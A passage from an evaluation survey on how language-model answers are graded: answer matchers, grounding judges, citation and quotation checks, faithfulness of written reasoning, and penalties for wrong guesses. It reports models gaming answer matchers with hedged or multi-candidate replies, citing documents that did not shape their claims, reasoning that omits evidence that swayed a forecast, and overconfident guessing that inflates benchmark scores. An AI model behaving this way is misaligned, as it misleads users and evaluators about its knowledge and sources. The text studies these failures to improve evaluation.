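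*SCI-Verifier* (2025) includes a prompt with a much stricter rule. If a response contains several answers, the grader compares only the final one with the key, and marks the response wrong if the final answer is unclear. A model can still revise its answer as it works, but it has to end with one. FactForm instead starts from 0.25 for any response that offers several candidates without choosing, whether or not one of them is right. A model with less than one chance in four of guessing correctly would therefore do better by naming two candidates than by picking one.

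Modern matchers aren't easily fooled by answers that are wordy, vague or offer several options. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) told models to write such answers and found that this mostly lowered their scores. However, one very small matcher was far too generous, and grading with partial credit was easier to exploit than marking answers simply right or wrong.

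Questions that ask for a list need a different safeguard. According to Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, a judge that grades a whole list at once tends to accept it if most of the items look plausible, even if some are invented. They instead pair each item with the most similar one in the answer key and have the judge grade each pair separately. Unpaired items count as wrong, so adding guesses can lower the score.

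### How strictness punishes readers

A model that has read the canal passage may well repeat its wording and reply "ten years after work began". To mark this reply correct, a grader needs the fact that work began in 1859, which is in neither the question nor the key. A matcher that doesn't see the passage would have to supply the date from memory, which it couldn't do for an obscure subject. A model that answers from memory is more likely to write "1869", the form in which the date usually appears, and will pass under any grading rule. This may partly explain why, in the nanochat experiments of Gu and colleagues, familiar answers lost more than half of their advantage when an LLM judge replaced exact match.

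An LLM judge can also penalize careful reading. Chae and colleagues used a judge that often rejected answers more detailed than a short official reply. The few wrong answers it accepted were generic and left out something essential, such as the Ministry of National Defense. This judge could therefore score a model that wrote safe generalities above one that had studied the regulations.

Evaluators can avoid part of the problem by asking for one answer in a stated form, such as a four-digit year. A model that has read the source is then less likely to paraphrase, and a model that guesses by giving a range or a list breaks the instructions. This works for dates and names, but not for answers that need a sentence or more of explanation.

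## Judging whether an answer is supported

A grader can tell whether an answer is correct from the answer key alone, but needs the supplied evidence to judge whether it establishes the answer. This judgment doesn't always require a key, which makes it especially useful for long responses, such as summaries, that have no short reference answer.

Suppose a model answers the canal question with "1869", cites the passage and quotes a sentence from it. A grader can check whether the cited source exists, whether the quotation is genuine, whether the source entails the answer (the answer must be true if the source is), and whether the supplied text was enough for anyone to answer the question. The table gives an example of what each check would catch and what it would miss.

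| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | A citation to a second passage, when there is only one | "1859", with a citation to the real passage |
| The quotation is genuine | The invented quotation "The canal opened in 1869" | "1859", with the genuine quotation "began in April 1859" |
| The source entails the answer | "1859", whatever the quotation | "1869", recalled from memory |
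| The text is sufficient | "1869", when the sentence about the first ships is missing | "1859", when the passage is complete |

The recalled answer in the third row is the hardest case, because the passage does support it.

### Genuine quotations

A program can do the first two checks. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used one on QEMem, an AI agent that answers questions about long past conversations. Before answering, the agent writes a set of cards, each with a claim, a source and a quotation. With Claude Opus 4.5, every card pointed to a real record and 99.1% of the quotations matched their source. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, 98.4% of the cards pointed to a real record and 90.0% of the quotations matched. The researchers point out that a match shows only that the quotation is accurate, not that the claim follows from it.

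Even deciding what counts as a match takes some judgment. In *GRACE*, Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 1,915 questions and answers about Canadian federal law, in which a language model had to quote the statute it relied on. Their program accepted exact copies, copies that differed only in formatting, and quotations assembled from separate fragments that each appeared word for word in the statute. Lawyers often quote this way, joining the opening words of a provision to the one subparagraph that applies. The researchers dropped the question if some of the fragments were missing from the statute.

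However, joining fragments can change their meaning. "Work on the Suez Canal began … ten years later, in November" is false, even though every word comes from the canal passage.

A complete and accurate quotation can mislead too. In one *GRACE* question, a foreign state's embassy in Ottawa buys a house for visiting diplomats. Section 4(1) of the relevant act prohibits non-Canadians from buying residential property, but section 4(4) exempts foreign states that buy it for diplomatic purposes. The dataset's answer quotes both and concludes that the purchase is lawful. An answer that quoted only section 4(1) would pass the quotation check and could easily conclude that the purchase is unlawful.

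Xu and colleagues therefore had another model, GLM-5.2, audit a sample of the answers. This judge had to work through the statute before it read each answer's conclusion. It then scored whether the legal claims came from the act, whether the reasoning supported the conclusion, and whether the answer dealt with every relevant provision. The researchers removed answers with low scores but kept those the judge hadn't examined. Much of the reasoning in *GRACE* may therefore be unchecked, although all the quotations have passed the matching program.

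The quotation check is most useful when a model has nothing to quote from. Xu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on their dataset, then tested the trained and original versions on 195 new questions, with and without the statute.

| Model | Quotations with the statute | Traceable to it | Quotations without the statute | Traceable to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57 | 78.9% | 184 | 3.3% |
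| Trained | 344 | 80.2% | 273 | 16.8% |

Without the statute, both versions kept quoting, and most of the quotations were untraceable. The original version produced three times as many quotations without the statute as with it.

With the statute, training increased the number of quotations sixfold but hardly changed the share that were traceable. That share leaves out claims made without a quotation. The original version produced only 57 quotations in 195 answers, so at least 138 answers had none.

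Citations have the same weakness. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a user asking how long Gabby, a character in *The Choice*, is in a coma. The model's answer has citations for the words "novel" and "the choice", but none for "three months", the only part the user asked about. A grader who averaged over the citations could give this answer a high score.

### Judging whether the source entails the claim

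Checking entailment usually requires a judge that understands the text, because a source can support a claim in different words. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) introduced a benchmark that checks for entailment in long responses. According to Google DeepMind (2024), it has 1,719 examples, each with a document, a request and an instruction to use only the document. There is no answer key. A response passes if it addresses the request and the document supports every claim that needs support.

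Because a response must address the request, a model can't score well with safe generalities. In one example from Cheng and colleagues, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell, and the response is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The company's report supports this sentence, but the sentence doesn't answer the question.

In 2025 Cheng and colleagues replaced the benchmark's judges. They compared candidate judges with human ratings of 320 responses. People considered 252 of the responses grounded in the document and 68 not grounded. These counts and those in the table are calculated from the published rates.

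| Judge | Grounded responses passed | Ungrounded responses rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (old) | 249 of 252 | 10 of 68 | 80.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (new) | 210 of 252 | 33 of 68 | 75.9% |
| GPT-5 (new) | 183 of 252 | 46 of 68 | 71.6% |
| A judge that passes everything | 252 of 252 | 0 of 68 | 78.8% |

The old judge was the most accurate of these only because most of the responses were supported. It missed 58 of the 68 unsupported ones. Cheng and colleagues therefore chose the new judges by a measure that weights the two kinds of response equally. The new judges find many more unsupported responses, but they also reject many supported ones, and both are less accurate overall than a judge that accepts every response.

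In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). A year earlier, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash had led with 83.6%. The top score probably fell because the judges became stricter, not because the models got worse. Other models have since overtaken all of these.

The benchmark averages the verdicts of two judge models from different companies because models tend to favour their own outputs. The four best scores still went to models from those companies, Google and OpenAI, but so did some of the worst, such as 36.2% for OpenAI's o3.

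The new judges passed an average of 78% of the human-rated responses that were grounded and 42% of those that were not. If they made errors at the same rates on the leaderboard, a model that never made an unsupported claim would score only about 78%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro would be close to that score. But a model whose every claim was unsupported would score 42%, which is more than o3 scored. Either o3 often failed to address the request, or the judges' error rates differ between models. Correcting the leaderboard scores with these rates would therefore be unsafe, although the same method can correct a judge's verdicts on correctness when its errors are stable.

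### Whether the text was sufficient

An entailment judge needs an answer to check. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, proposed a test that doesn't. A text C is sufficient for a question Q if

there is some answer A′ that is a plausible answer to Q, given the information in C

The test needs neither a response nor an answer key, so evaluators can run it before any model answers. The text can be sufficient even if it is wrong. If the canal passage says "thirty-seven years later" by mistake, it still passes because it leads to a definite answer.

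Sufficiency can depend on small details. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which country Ali lives in, and the text is "Ali lives in Paris." The text is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend makes it sufficient, since no train runs from Texas to France.

Joren and colleagues had people label whether each of 115 texts was sufficient to answer its paired question. Many pairs were hard because the text discussed the right subject without answering the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, shown one worked example, agreed with 93% of the labels. Its published rates imply that it judged four insufficient texts sufficient and four sufficient texts insufficient. A model trained to judge entailment, which also received the reference answer, agreed with 83%. Checking whether the reference answer appears in the text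 matched 81%, but this method would wrongly label the canal passage insufficient because it doesn't contain "1869".

The researchers then used Gemini to label questions from three existing benchmarks. On Musique, whose questions require combining several facts, Gemini labeled 55.4% of the supplied texts insufficient, although the benchmark's builders had chosen the texts themselves. The strongest models of the time still answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the text was insufficient, and all of these correct answers were lucky in the sense used here.

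Labelling errors can't explain much of this. If Gemini made errors on Musique at the same rate as on the 115 labelled pairs, about 5% of the texts it called insufficient would really be sufficient, which could add at most about five points to such a rate.

Joren and colleagues think that recall accounts for most of the correct answers given with insufficient text, but some remained after they excluded questions that the model could answer without any text. A few of these were answers to yes/no questions or choices between two bands, which a model can guess. In other cases, the text supplied part of the answer and the model recalled the rest. One text listed the actresses in a television series but not their roles, and the question asked for a role. A model that uses the list to recall the role has used the text, even though the text alone doesn't support its answer. So when a model answers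 correctly with insufficient text, something else must have contributed to the answer, but the model may still have used the text.

Supplying text also made models answer more often. In one comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without retrieved text and 19% with it, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% without it and 52% with it. Some of the additional answers were well supported, but the models also gave wrong answers to many questions whose texts were insufficient.

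### Scoring correctness and support together

Li and colleagues measured how often a response was both correct and fully supported, because a correct answer can include invented details and a fully supported one can leave out half of what the user asked for. They compared QEMem with three other memory systems on 240 questions from LoCoMo, a benchmark about long conversations, and weighted the results to represent the whole benchmark.

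Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the answers for all four systems and also judged whether they were grounded. The judge saw the relevant parts of the original conversations, but not the reference answers or which system had produced each response. It divided each response into factual claims and checked each one. If it found no evidence for a claim, the researchers searched the conversation again before it gave a final verdict. A response counted as fully grounded only if every claim the judge could check was supported.

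| System | Correct (all 1,540 questions) | Correct and fully grounded | Claims per response | Final answer grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEMORI | 80.7% | 55.4% | 4.90 | 76.7% |
| MemR³ | 83.8% | 58.9% | 5.75 | 75.8% |
| QEMem | 91.4% | 73.2% | 2.73 | 79.3% |
| SimpleMem | 81.2% | 73.6% | 2.38 | 82.3% |

QEMem was ten points more accurate than SimpleMem, but the two were almost equal when responses also had to be fully grounded. Of QEMem's responses, 17.9% were correct without being fully grounded. Another 4.5% were fully grounded but incorrect, for example because a list was missing some items.

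NEMORI and MemR³ had fewer fully supported responses, mostly because they made more claims per response. In all four systems, 90–93% of individual claims were supported. If each claim has a 92% chance of being supported, independently of the others, all the claims will be supported in 66% of five-claim responses (0.92⁵) and in about 81% of responses with two or three claims. The actual figures were 62–66% for NEMORI and MemR³ and 78–82% for the other two systems. When the judge considered only the claims that made up the final answer, the differences between systems were no longer statistically significant.

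The judge's verdicts weren't very stable. When the researchers presented the same evidence in a different order, 5 of 40 verdicts changed. They also inspected 29 disputed verdicts by hand and found 9 wrong. The error rate across all verdicts is unknown, but it is presumably lower, since these were the disputed ones.

Another problem is that the judge compared each response with the original conversation, not with what the system had retrieved from it. NEMORI's retrieved records covered all the annotated evidence for only 68.8% of questions, so a response could count as grounded because of a line of dialogue that the model never received. To find lucky answers, a judge would have to check each response against the exact input the model received.

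### Citations added after the answer

Even a perfect entailment judge can't determine whether the cited source influenced the answer. In some systems it can't have, because the model writes the answer first and a search program then looks for documents that agree with it. The citations may help a reader check the answer, but they don't show where it came from.

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the model received the cited document and the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. They tested Command R+, a 2024 model built for answering questions from documents. It receives the documents before it answers, which gives its citations a better chance of being faithful. But it first writes a complete answer without citations, then writes a version with them.

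In the copied-phrase experiment described in the first section, the results depended strongly on the kind of document that received the phrase. The model cited 12% of the altered documents when they had been chosen at random, 57% when it had previously judged them relevant but not cited them, and 55% when it had cited them for something else. These figures cover only cases where the model repeated its earlier statement.

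The two higher rates probably overestimate unfaithful citation, because a relevant document may have supported the statement even without the added phrase, and citing it would then be reasonable. The rate for random documents doesn't have this problem, but a document on an unrelated subject is also easy to reject. Even so, copied words alone sometimes led to a citation.

### Written reasoning as evidence of use

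Many models reason in writing before they answer. If a model's reasoning goes through both sentences of the canal passage and adds ten to 1859, a reader would naturally conclude that the model used the passage. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested how well written reasoning reflects the evidence that affects an answer. Their 8-billion-parameter model reads news articles and estimates the probability of its forecast.

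The researchers removed one article at a time, 1,303 times in all, and measured how much the forecast and the reasoning changed. For the forecast, they compared the average of three responses with and without the article. For the reasoning, they measured how much more the wording changed than it did between repeated runs on the same articles.

In 460 cases, the probability moved by more than five percentage points. In 107 of these (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. Across all the cases, changes in the probability and changes in the reasoning were only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.22, so a reader of the reasoning would often have missed an article's influence.

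The figure of 23% is only a rough estimate of hidden influence. An average of three forecasts can move by five points by chance, so some of the 107 removals may have had no real effect. The measure of reasoning counts words, so it could miss a change from "likely" to "unlikely" in an otherwise identical text. It also doesn't show whether the reasoning mentioned the article before the article was removed.

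A second experiment tested disclosure more directly. The researchers added one misleading article, written by Claude Sonnet, to each of 489 questions. Claude Sonnet also judged whether the model's reasoning mentioned the article.

| Result | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| The article swayed the forecast and the reasoning mentioned it | 81.2% |
| The reasoning mentioned the article, but the forecast resisted it | 14.7% |
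| The article swayed the forecast and the reasoning didn't mention it | 2.5% |
| Neither | 1.6% |

The misleading articles often changed the model's answers, but its responses usually mentioned them. A question counted as disclosed if any of its three responses mentioned the article. Even counting responses individually, only 3.8% of those swayed by the article failed to mention it. The misleading articles had large effects and were probably hard to leave out of the reasoning, whereas many of the real articles had small effects or repeated one another, so these results don't guarantee that the model would mention ordinary evidence as reliably.

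A model may also have more or less settled on its answer before it writes out its reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues made a larger model from the same family answer immediately, with its reasoning left empty. On 67% of the questions, it gave the same answer that it usually gave after reasoning, and its accuracy was only 1.9 points lower. So for many questions, the model didn't need the written steps to reach its answer.

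The model may still have used the articles, which were in the prompt both times. The smaller model was right on 86–94% of questions when the articles contained the answer and on 26–33% when they didn't. Some of that gap may exist because the questions with answers in the articles were easier, but a model's answers can clearly depend on the evidence without depending on what the model writes about it.

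Internal signals can help where the written reasoning fails. Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe to estimate from the smaller model's internal state whether its forecast was right. The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of the 107 cases where the reasoning hadn't changed. But this method needs access to the model's internals and compares two runs, so it can't be used on a single response.

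#### Incomplete notes

Missing reasoning doesn't prove that a model guessed, either. In *AWM*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that answers questions about long documents and takes notes as it looks at the pages. They gave a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, the right pages for 500 questions, and it answered 181 correctly. A second model, given only the question and the agent's notes, failed on 77 of those 181 (42.5%).

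The notes were often too vague to be useful. The researchers give the example "the chart shows trends", where a useful note would give the actual percentage. But the agent could see the pages when it answered, so it may have read the right number and not written it down.

Good notes don't prove that the model used the evidence either. The second model answered only 2.6% of questions correctly without notes, so notes that let it answer correctly must contain real information. But that information could be just the answer, without the evidence for it.

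Incomplete records will probably become more common. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so a missing explanation doesn't prove a guess.

#### What one response can establish

A single response can sometimes show that the model didn't base its answer only on the supplied text. If the text doesn't contain enough information to answer the question and the model still gives a specific answer, it must have guessed or added something from memory. A model that invents a quotation, however, may still have based its answer on the source.

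No single response can prove that a model used the evidence. Zhang and Li proved that this limit applies to agents' complete records, and using a better judge doesn't remove it.

A grader can judge from one response whether the evidence supports the answer, and people can measure the grader's error rate by checking a sample of its verdicts. To establish whether the model used the evidence, an evaluator has to run the model again with different evidence.

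## Scoring rules that penalize wrong guesses

Evaluators who can't tell which answers were guesses can still try to remove the advantage of guessing. Under plain accuracy, a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and an abstention both score 0, so a guess can raise a model's score but can't lower it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday. The model has a 1-in-365 chance of scoring a point if it answers "September 10" and no chance if it admits that it doesn't know.

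In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that when wrong answers and abstentions both score zero, guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. This is because, whatever a test-taker believes about a question, at least one possible answer must have some chance of being right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in the preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that giving the model documents to search doesn't remove the problem, since a model whose search finds nothing conclusive still scores better by guessing.

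### The classic correction for guessing

Exam designers faced this problem long before language models existed. Their usual remedy is the correction for guessing, also called formula scoring, which Frary (1988) explains in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*:

corrected score = R − W/(k − 1)

R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and k the number of options per question. Blanks count as neither. In one of Frary's examples, a student taking a 50-question test with five options per question gets 25 right and 12 wrong and leaves 13 blank. The corrected score is 25 − 12/4 = 22. The formula subtracts 3 points on the assumption that the 12 wrong answers came from about 15 blind guesses, 3 of which were lucky.

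A blind guess is right with probability 1/k and otherwise loses 1/(k − 1) of a point, so its expected score is

1/k − ((k − 1)/k) × 1/(k − 1) = 0

Someone who guesses blindly on 40 four-option questions will, on average, get 10 right and 30 wrong, for a corrected score of zero. But a guesser who happens to get 14 right scores about 5, and the formula can't be used to identify which answers were lucky.

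The correction assumes that people either know an answer or pick blindly, which Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called "usually totally implausible". A person who knows only that the Suez Canal opened before the twentieth century can rule out 1969 and guess among the other three years. The expected score for that guess is 1/3 − (2/3) × (1/3) = 1/9 of a point. Exam instructions therefore usually advise students to guess whenever they can eliminate an option, and timid students who leave such questions blank lose points they should have had.

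When every question has the same number of options, the correction can change the ranking of models only if some of them leave blanks. If none do, the corrected score divided by the number of questions is (s − c)/(1 − c), the same formula used earlier to correct scores without images for chance. This lowers the scores but keeps their order.

### Choosing a penalty

The penalty doesn't have to depend on the number of options. If a wrong answer costs L points and the model's answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

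p − (1 − p)L

Abstaining scores 0, so the model should answer only if p is greater than

t = L/(1 + L)

The classic correction sets the penalty L to 1/(k − 1) for a question with k options, which gives a threshold t of 1/k. With four options, the penalty is a third of a point and the threshold is 25%, the success rate of a blind guess. Any partial knowledge raises the chance of success above 25%, so answering still raises the expected score. Discouraging such guesses requires a larger penalty.

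For a model that has a 60% chance of being right, the best choice depends on L:

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | answer |
| 1/3 (classic, four options) | 25% | 0.60 − 0.13 = 0.47 | answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 | answer |
| 3 | 75% | 0.60 − 1.20 = −0.60 | abstain |

Evaluators can get the same threshold by giving t points for an abstention, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a third version of the rule. At a threshold of 0.85, a right answer scores 0.15, a wrong one scores −0.85 and an abstention scores 0. The paper notes that the rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that a model knows its chance of being right.

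High penalties also require an accurate grader, because rejecting a right answer lowers the model's score by 1 + L points. The fire-safety judge described earlier accepted 85% of correct answers. With L = 9, a model that was always right would average 0.85 − 0.15 × 9 = −0.5 points per answer from that judge, so it would score higher by never answering.

### How existing benchmarks treat abstention

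Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine graded responses only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". These nine included GPQA, MMLU-Pro, the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model rates responses to real users from 1 to 10. "I don't know" might get a 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while the rubric allows a 5 or 6 for a fair response that contains hallucinations (plausible false statements).

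Kalai and colleagues propose adding penalties for wrong answers to these benchmarks and stating the penalty in each prompt. Exams such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the SAT told students about the penalty so they could decide when to guess. If the prompt doesn't mention it, a model that rarely guesses will tend to do poorly when the penalty is low, and one that often guesses will tend to do poorly when it is high. A model given the penalty could do well in both cases.

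### The SimpleQA experiment

The test used SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions without supplied evidence. Four models that were at the frontier in late 2025 answered the plain questions first, then the same questions with a stated confidence threshold of 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9, which corresponds to a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9 for a wrong answer.

They also tried a simple way to reduce guessing. The model answered twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. When the stated threshold was 0, the prompt told the model never to abstain, so it chose the better of its two answers instead.

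Each cell in the table gives the average score per question, first without this check and then with it.

| Model | No rule stated, L = 0 | No rule stated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
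| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered all four scores in the first column, so a developer who cares only about accuracy would reject it. But the first two columns together imply that it cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from 28% of questions to 9%, while right answers fell by 10 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, all four models would score higher with the check if the penalty for a wrong answer were more than about half a point.

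Kalai and colleagues emphasize that the check helps in every condition where the prompt states the rule. However, it also helped at L = 1 when the prompt omitted the rule, so the penalty alone was enough for caution to improve scores. At L = 0, the gain came from a different procedure, which chooses between two answers and never abstains. Stating the rule had its clearest benefit at L = 1 without the check, where scores rose for every model, most of all for Grok 4 (from 0.02 to 0.22).

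The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so they would have scored higher by never answering. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. It could also mean that the models estimated their chances of being right fairly well but didn't use the threshold to decide whether to answer.

A comparison of two smaller OpenAI models shows how much guessing can distort a ranking. The last column is the score at L = 1, in points per 100 questions.

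| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini, no rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, told always to answer | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −54.9 |
| o4-mini, told always to answer | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | −59.1 |

With no scoring rule stated, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models had to answer, GPT-5-mini was slightly ahead, so o4-mini's lead seems to have come from guessing more often.

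GPT-5-mini also tended to abstain on questions it would have gotten wrong. When instructed to answer, it attempted about 62 more questions per 100 but got only about 6 more right. If its other answers stayed the same, it was right on roughly 9% of the questions it had first declined, compared with 43% of those it had first answered.

### Whether models follow a stated penalty

Other researchers have found that models respond little to stated penalties. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes frontier models as "effectively penalty-blind". *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested models on three benchmarks, from school mathematics to Humanity's Last Exam. The models kept answering almost every question even when the penalty was so high that they should have declined most of them.

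When abstention does rise, the threshold may not be the cause. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a stated threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", they abstained on 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points.

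Without the added line, the higher threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points, the opposite of what the rule requires. Some versions also declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one, and the worst did so on 40% of questions. A model that followed the rule with a stable estimate of its chances of being right would never do this. In eight other models, with up to 32 billion parameters, abstention rose by at most 4.8 points with the added line. The frontier models in the SimpleQA experiment did respond to the threshold, so these results may not extend to them.

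Moon also tested having a program, rather than the model, decide whether to answer. The program prompted the model to judge whether its own answer was correct, converted the response into a probability using questions with known answers, and submitted the answer only if this probability exceeded the threshold. At thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, it submitted 46%, 17% and 4% of answers. At 0.5, this method scored clearly higher than letting the models decide. But when Moon derived the conversion from one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, less familiar set, the scores at 0.75 fell below the score for always abstaining.

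Training can help, but not yet reliably. *Honesty over Accuracy* uses the penalties as rewards in training, and separate models trained for each penalty still outperform a single model that has to adjust. Moon trained one 7-billion-parameter model with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. Adding the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share it answered at 0.75 from 1% to more than 93%. Evaluators therefore need to compare a model's decisions at several thresholds and with different wordings to see whether it is following the rule.

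### Penalties in current benchmarks

Some evaluators penalize wrong answers. According to Kalai and colleagues, Anthropic has used a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which is the case L = 1. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses the same rule for AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions from fields such as law, health and software. When the benchmark launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that frontier models scored only slightly above zero.

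On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, so given its score, it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. Ranked by accuracy alone, Fable 5.1 would be ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, the same answers would give Gemini 4 Carbon about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2.

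Much of the recent progress seems to come from declining more often. Artificial Analysis calculates a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and declined questions. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports a hallucination rate of 88% and an accuracy of 54% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%. The newer benchmark has different questions, but that would hardly explain such a large drop.

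These scores penalize wrong answers, but the models may not be told about the penalty. Artificial Analysis explains the rule to readers of its leaderboard but doesn't say whether the prompt includes it. If the prompt leaves it out, the benchmark measures how cautious a model is by default, not whether the model can adjust to different stakes.

### Confidence is different from support

All of these rules depend on how likely an answer is to be marked right, regardless of what the answer is based on. A model that remembers the canal's opening date and is 90% sure of it has an expected score of 0.90 − 0.10 × 3 = 0.60 at L = 3, so it should answer without opening the passage and will usually be rewarded. The calculation is the same if the sentence about the first ships is missing and the key still contains 1869, even though the passage no longer supports the answer.

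Conversely, a model might work out 1869 from the complete passage but be only 60% sure it has understood the text correctly. At L = 3 it should abstain, even though the passage fully supports its answer.

A penalty gives a model some reason to read. If reading raises its chance of being right from 90% to 98%, its expected score rises by 0.08 × (1 + L), which is 0.08 without a penalty, 0.32 at L = 3 and 0.80 at L = 9. But the gain is smaller for facts the model remembers better, and close to zero for those it knows well.

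Penalties work best against unsupported answers when nobody could know the missing information. In Bronder's test with incomplete tables, Qwen3-32B gave 21 unsupported answers, of which 11 were right by luck. Together, the 21 answers earn 11 points under plain accuracy, 1 point with a penalty of L = 1 per wrong answer, and −19 points with L = 3.

To discourage unsupported answers in general, evaluators could give credit only to answers that are both right and supported, and penalize everything else except abstention. The p in the formula would then be the chance that the answer meets both conditions. A model that remembered 1869 but saw that the passage didn't establish it should abstain, however good its memory. Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a benchmark of legal work that Artificial Analysis runs, has a similar rule. Judges check each piece of work against the source documents, and work that contains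 a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

Such a rule would still reward a model that recalls 1869 when the complete passage supports it. To make recall unprofitable there, evaluators would have to include passages that contradict common beliefs, tell the model to answer from the passage, and grade accordingly. Suppose that a share q of the passages are altered in this way, and that a model which ignores them all is right on a share m of the unaltered items and none of the altered ones. It is then right on (1 − q)m of all items. Answering from memory is worse than abstaining if this is below the threshold t, which happens when

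q > 1 − t/m

If m is 90%, evaluators need to alter more than a sixth of the passages at t = 0.75, and more than four-ninths at t = 0.5, for abstention to score higher than recall. Without a penalty, recall scores higher unless every passage is altered. The calculation assumes the model can't recognize the altered passages. If it can, it could read only those and answer the rest from memory.

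## How separating out guesses changes benchmark conclusions

Most published scores come from benchmarks that don't penalize guesses. People use these scores to claim that a model has a skill, that it beats another model or human experts, or that models have improved since last year. Answers that didn't come from the evidence weaken some of these claims much more than others.

### Levels, rankings, progress and experts

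Guessing directly affects any claim that a model can read, because the claim depends on how high the model scores. Suppose Model D scores 80% on a reading benchmark and 40% without the passages. The passages changed D's answers from wrong to right on at least 40% of the questions. D may have read the passages for the other questions too, as Model C would have, but we can't tell from the two scores.

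Separating out guesses changes rankings less. The table compares D with another invented model, E, in two situations. The last column gives the gain from the passages as a share of the possible improvement.

| No-evidence scores | Model | With passages | Without passages | Gain | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | D | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 67% |
| Equal | E | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 50% |
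| Different | D | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 50% |
| Different | E | 70% | 30% | 40 points | 57% |

If both models score 40% without the passages, D stays ahead on every measure. Guessing makes its lead look smaller, because a 10-point lead on all the questions is a 17-point lead on the 60% that neither model could answer without reading. If D scores 60% without the passages and E scores 30%, E gains more from them on both measures. D still gives more correct answers on this benchmark, but the scores no longer support the claim that it reads better.

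Claims about progress can fail in the same way. Suppose last year's best model scored 60% with the passages and 20% without them, and this year's scores 75% and 50%. Each achieved half of its possible gain from the passages, so the whole 15-point rise could come from better recall. This is a danger with any benchmark that has been public for a year. But better guessing can't explain Gemini 3 Pro's lead over the older o1 on MicroVQA.

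Guessing also distorts comparisons with experts, because people and models can guess different questions. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and experts get 70. If the model can answer 50 of them from the wording alone, it got only 30 of the other 50 right, or 60%. Experts who did equally well on both halves would have got 70% of the other 50 right and would be the better readers. The text-only model that outperformed radiologists on chest X-ray questions is an extreme case of this problem.

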